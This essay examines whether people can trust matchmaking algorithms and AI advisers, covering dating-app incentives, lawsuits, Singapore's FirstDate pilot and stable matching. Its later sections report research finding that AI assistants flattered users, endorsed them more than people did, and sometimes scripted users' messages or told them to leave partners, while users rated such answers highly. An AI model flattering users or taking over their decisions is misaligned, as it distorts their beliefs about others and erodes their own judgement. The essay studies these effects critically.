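Suppose a woman marries John because a program scored their match at 90 per cent. The couple are happy for thirty years, and then it turns out that the program had assigned its scores at random. The score was worthless as a forecast, but it is harder to call the marriage a failure. If believing in the score made them try harder, their kindness and patience were still real, and so is the history they share.

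Accuracy still matters, because believing a program can harm people as well as help them. In OkCupid's experiment, good matches who saw a low score were less likely to talk, and a woman who trusts a random program may give up on a man who would have suited her. She may also stay for years with a man who treats her badly, because she assumes the program chose him for a reason she can't see.

Believing in a score resembles commitment, since in both cases she helps make John the right choice by how she acts. But the two differ once she learns the truth about the program. If she committed herself to John for his patience, the news gives her no reason to reconsider him. If she stayed through ten bad years only because of the 90 per cent score, she no longer has a reason to stay.

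## Whose interests the algorithm serves, and what reliance does to the person

A woman who stays with John because of a random score assumes that the program was designed to find her a good husband. But a company could also show her a high score to sell her something. So far, this report has treated q, the algorithm's chance of picking the better partner, as depending on how much the algorithm can find out. It also depends on the matchmaker's motives, because a matchmaker may know which man is better for her and still recommend the other one.

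### Knowing her interests and acting on them

Suppose a program can tell which of two men is better for the woman 90 per cent of the time. If it always gives its honest view, q is 0.90. Now suppose that in four cases out of ten the company names whichever man is more profitable, and that profit has nothing to do with who would make the better husband. Then q falls to

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

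With the earlier numbers (p = 0.55, L = 100 and v = 15), deferring is better only if q is above 0.70, so she would still do slightly better by deferring. But if the company earns most from disappointed customers who come back, it might name the man it thinks is worse in those four cases. Then q would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58, and she would do better to choose for herself.

In those four cases, the program's knowledge makes things worse for her. Without that knowledge, it could send her to the worse man only half the time, but with 90 per cent accuracy it can do so nine times out of ten. Good intentions aren't enough either, since her mother may want only her happiness and still choose no better than a coin toss. The woman can reasonably trust a matchmaker only if it knows what is good for her and acts on that knowledge.

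Harari told Nautilus that a system that knows people better than they know themselves can manipulate their emotions and sell them anything, including a politician. He wants algorithms to serve individuals, not just the corporations and governments that run them.

A matchmaker's data can also end up serving someone with no interest in the match. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai access to millions of users' data, including photos and locations, despite promising in its privacy policy not to share data this way. Straight Arrow News' *FTC levies no fines after dating site caught* reports that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The company behind OkCupid settled without paying a fine, and a spokesperson said the practices were out of date.

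### What each way of charging rewards

Daniel First's objection that companies design algorithms for profit is stronger or weaker depending on what customers pay for. One matchmaker might charge a hypothetical $30 a month, while another charges for each date. Known, a San Francisco start-up, charges $15 per date, according to the Los Angeles Times.

| Customer | Income from $30 a month | Income from $15 a date |
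|---|---|---|
| Meets her husband on her second date, after two months | $60 | $30 |
| Goes on 24 dates in two years and meets nobody she wants to keep seeing | $720 | $360 |
| Stays for two years and goes on no dates | $720 | $0 |

Known's chief executive, Celeste Amadon, says the fee makes people turn up and gives the company a reason to find matches they want to meet. The last row supports her. A company that charges by the month can earn a lot from a user who never goes on a date, while Known earns nothing from that user.

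But both companies earn twelve times as much from the woman with 24 unsuccessful dates as from the woman who finds a husband. A matchmaker who charges per date profits from introductions that look promising, whether or not they lead to a lasting relationship. The matchmaker could make money by sending a client a long series of charming men who don't want to settle down.

Reputation works against this incentive, because a happy bride may recommend the service to her friends and a woman who has wasted two years may warn hers. At these prices, though, the subscription company would need at least $660 of new business from the bride's recommendation to earn as much from her as from the second woman.

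Apps also charge for access to particular people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Hinge users could spend $3.99 to send a "rose" to a "standout" profile. *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* (Varona, 2026) reports that a user sued Match.com in July 2026, alleging that it attracts subscribers by advertising their "most compatible" matches without first telling them that this feature costs extra. If the allegation is true and the compatibility scores are any good, the company knows whom a customer should meet but doesn't act on it until the customer pays again.

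### The lawsuit against Match Group

Some users have accused the largest dating company of deliberately keeping them single. On Valentine's Day 2024 they sued Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and The League, in federal court in California. They claimed that the company promises to help users find relationships but designs its apps with addictive, game-like features that lock them into "a perpetual pay-to-play loop" (Associated Press, 2024).

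Match Group called the lawsuit "ridiculous". Top Class Actions (2024) reports that the company also argued that countless users had started relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps. That doesn't refute the claim, because an app could lead to many marriages and still make each user search for longer than necessary. To find out whether Match Group's apps do this, someone would need to see which designs the company tested and why it kept the ones it did.

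Whitford's *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says* (2024) reports that a US magistrate judge sent the dispute to arbitration in December 2024 because the users had accepted an arbitration agreement in the apps' terms of service. The users had argued that the agreement was void and unconscionable. The judge did not decide whether their claims about the apps were right. Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024) explains that the judge also put the lawsuit on hold and that each user must now bring a claim individually.

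### When the state is the matchmaker

A government doesn't need its matchmaking service to make a profit. In autumn 2026 Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) launched FirstDate, a pilot for unmarried government workers aged 21 to 35. Users fill in a questionnaire about their values, habits and dealbreakers, and receive at most one match per round. *Singapore is using a Nobel-winning matching formula* (Sataua, 2026) describes the pilot as a test of whether fewer choices help people build a connection.

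The match comes with a compatibility score and a personal note but no photo. Both people have three days to accept, and they see each other's contact details only if both agree, according to The Straits Times' *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers*. In The Straits Times' *FirstDate will not match public officers with colleagues from same agency* (2026), the psychologist Kenneth Tan said the lack of a profit motive makes the service more trustworthy.

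But governments have aims of their own. Singapore, which now has a record low birth rate, set up a matchmaking unit in 1984 to encourage graduates to marry and, it hoped, have children. The Business Times' *The government played Cupid. Did sparks fly?* (2026) traces the unit's history to its closure, which the government confirmed in 2025. If officials judged a matchmaker by the number of births, it would have a reason to steer a woman who wanted no children towards men who wanted large families.

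GovTech, however, says that the idea for FirstDate came from a staff hackathon and that no other agency commissioned it. Nothing GovTech has said suggests that the algorithm favours couples who are likely to have children. The service does reward users for meeting, offering each S$30 in vouchers for activities such as a walk in the park. One user told The Business Times that the voucher gave him an extra push to go. Another, a 24-year-old civil servant, at first found it "really dystopian" that the government would pay her to go out with a man it had picked, but she liked him, and they decided to do without the vouchers.

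The state is also these users' employer. GovTech doesn't match people who work for the same agency, but most of the users who spoke to the newspaper still asked for anonymity so that colleagues wouldn't recognise them. A woman who tells a dating app that she plans to leave her job in two years to have a baby might not want her employer to run the app.

### Two people whose wishes conflict

Even a matchmaking algorithm with no aims of its own serves more than one person. If John has told it in confidence that he gambles, it can't both keep his secret and warn the woman it is about to introduce to him. It also may not be able to give everyone the partner they want most.

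FirstDate pairs people with a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. When the men propose, each man first asks the woman he likes best. Each woman provisionally keeps her best offer and rejects the others. The rejected men ask their next choices, and a woman may drop the man she is holding if someone she prefers asks. The process stops when no rejected man has anyone left to ask.

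Suppose that two men and two women rank each other like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| John | Anna | Beth |
| Paul | Beth | Anna |
| Anna | Paul | John |
| Beth | John | Paul |

If the men propose, John asks Anna and Paul asks Beth. Each woman has only one offer, so she keeps it. Both men get their first choice and both women get their second. If the women propose, Anna asks Paul and Beth asks John, so both women get their first choice and both men get their second.

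Both results are stable, which means that no man and woman would rather have each other than the partners they were given. When the men propose, Anna would rather have Paul and Beth would rather have John, but both men prefer the partners they have. When the women propose, the men would rather swap partners, but the women prefer the partners they have.

The pattern holds for groups of any size. Each person who proposes gets the partner they like best among those they could have in a stable arrangement, and each person who receives proposals gets the one they like least. So the system's designer has to decide which side it favours.

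Each result here gives two people their first choice and two their second, so counting first choices doesn't help choose between them. The designer could toss a coin, let the men propose in one round and the women in the next, or consider how much each person cares. If Anna would be miserable with John and the other three hardly mind whom they get, the women should probably propose. But that means comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which brings back the problem of units that Villiger raised.

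Anna can also improve her result by lying. Suppose the men propose, and she tells the program that she would rather stay single than be with John. She rejects him, so he asks Beth. Beth prefers him to Paul, so she drops Paul, who then asks Anna. Both women now have their first choice. The lie is risky because if Beth had preferred Paul, she would have kept him, and Anna would have ended up with nobody.

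The procedure also depends on the rankings it starts from. FirstDate's users answer questions about themselves and what they want, and the program turns those answers into rankings of people they have never met. Tan told The Straits Times that the procedure allocates people to each other but doesn't establish whether they will get on. A match can be stable according to the program's rankings and still fail when the two people meet, because the rankings were wrong.

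### What people already ask AI about their partners

Many people take their relationship problems to general AI assistants, which have no candidate partners to offer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant weakens people's control over their own lives. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A single conversation rarely reveals what someone deeply values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They count it as a mild case when a woman asks whether to send a message now, and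 as a severe case when she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

Another AI model did the rating. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Personal relationships were also the most common subject when people handed their actions and decisions over to the assistant.

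In some of these conversations, Claude wrote every message that a user sent to someone they were dating and told the user to wait three or four hours before sending it. In others, it called a partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. Users asked it questions like "does he love me". Claude had usually heard only one side of the story, whereas Harari's Google would also have read Paul's emails. When conversations risked distorting people's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking.

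In 0.018 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, a user sent a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may not go back and tell the assistant.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, but the share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. The ratings came from people who chose to give them and don't show how anyone felt about the advice a year later.

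A company that trains an assistant to win approval may therefore reward it for taking over. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to judge which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. So the training signal didn't strongly push the assistant to take over, but didn't discourage it either.

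### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can win approval by telling people they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to an AI about a real conflict in their lives.

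People who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show that flattery ends relationships. But if the woman asks a flattering assistant about each quarrel with John, she may gradually come to think much worse of him than he deserves, while trusting the assistant more each time.

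People don't always prefer an adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. The first recommended what the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same thing for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite.

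Participants chose the third adviser 40 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others. This gives some hope that people would accept an adviser who shared their values and told them they were wrong. But the participants had no real quarrel to settle, and it is easier to welcome an adviser's disagreement about an imaginary birthday party than about one's own marriage.

Participants also became more cautious when they imagined giving the advisers more power. They turned down all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing one to consult on a new task, and 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

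### Whether reliance weakens judgement

Even honest advice might leave the woman less able to judge for herself. Harari told Nautilus that people who follow Google Maps for a couple of years no longer know their own city. In theory they can still ignore the app, but they have lost the gut instinct for when to do so.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, recognise what matters to them or act on it. They give the example of people who use satellite navigation, who no longer need to steer by the stars but are no less able to go where they want.

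By that standard, a driver who can't read a map has lost little as long as her phone works. Judging a partner is different, because the woman will still need that skill after the wedding.

The reply is that good advice can teach. The high-school experiment that Cosmos Institute cites gives this some support. The students who did worse in the exam had used an ordinary version of ChatGPT, while another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers. Bastani and colleagues found that the group given hints did much better during practice, and then about as well in the exam as students who had never used ChatGPT. The hints largely prevented the harm but didn't leave the students better at mathematics.

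A matchmaking program could also ask the woman before each date how much she expects to enjoy herself, and ask afterwards how it went. After twenty dates, it could show her that she nearly always overrates men who write witty messages. She might then predict her next date better than before, even without the program.

The exercise works for dates because she learns the result the same evening. It might not make her a better judge of husbands, because she would need much longer to learn how a marriage turns out.

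How much people learn or lose probably depends on how they use the advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, say people delegate a decision when they act on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. They accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and show people options they would have missed. But they say researchers have hardly begun to study how repeated delegation affects people's ability to think for themselves. Harari's claim about maps is therefore a plausible but untested warning about choosing partners.

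### What a trustworthy matchmaker would need

To earn the woman's trust, a matchmaking company would first have to tell her what its algorithm is designed to achieve. "Helping you find love" is too vague. She needs to know whether the company measures success by subscriptions, dates, marriages or births, and what it earns if she leaves tomorrow. She also needs to know whose wishes the algorithm favours when hers conflict with someone else's.

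It would then need a record of achieving that aim, checked by someone other than the company. Fullerton (2026), in *Dating Appdates Oct '26*, reports that the Tokyo government's dating app has led to at least 285 marriages since September 2024, but some of those people would have married anyway. The Aphrodite Project, a student service in Singapore that uses the same procedure as FirstDate, says it has matched more than 107,000 people and recorded 14 engagements and marriages. If each person had only one match, that is about one for every 3,800 pairs. Students are young and many may not report a later wedding, so this rate doesn't show that the service fails. A woman can't learn from either figure whether she would do better by choosing for herself.

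The matchmaker's reasons would also have to be open to challenge. If it rejected Paul because of a debt he has paid off, she should be able to find that out and correct the error. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that doctors and lawyers are accountable for their advice, whereas someone who follows an AI's answer may have nobody to hold responsible.

Complaining about a dating app is especially hard. Almost all the major apps, including Tinder, Hinge and Bumble, require users to arbitrate individually and give up the right to sue as a group, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Swiping Right to Arbitration*. But a woman who suspects that an app is hiding her best matches can't learn much from her own account, because three bad months might be bad luck. Only a comparison of thousands of accounts would reveal a pattern.

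Finally, she should be able to leave easily. FirstDate does fairly well on this, since users can refuse a match, deactivate their accounts and ask for their information to be removed. Deleting an account helps less if the company has already passed her photos to someone else, as OkCupid allegedly did. And if an app has written her messages and settled her quarrels for three years, she may find it hard to manage without the app, even if closing her account is easy.
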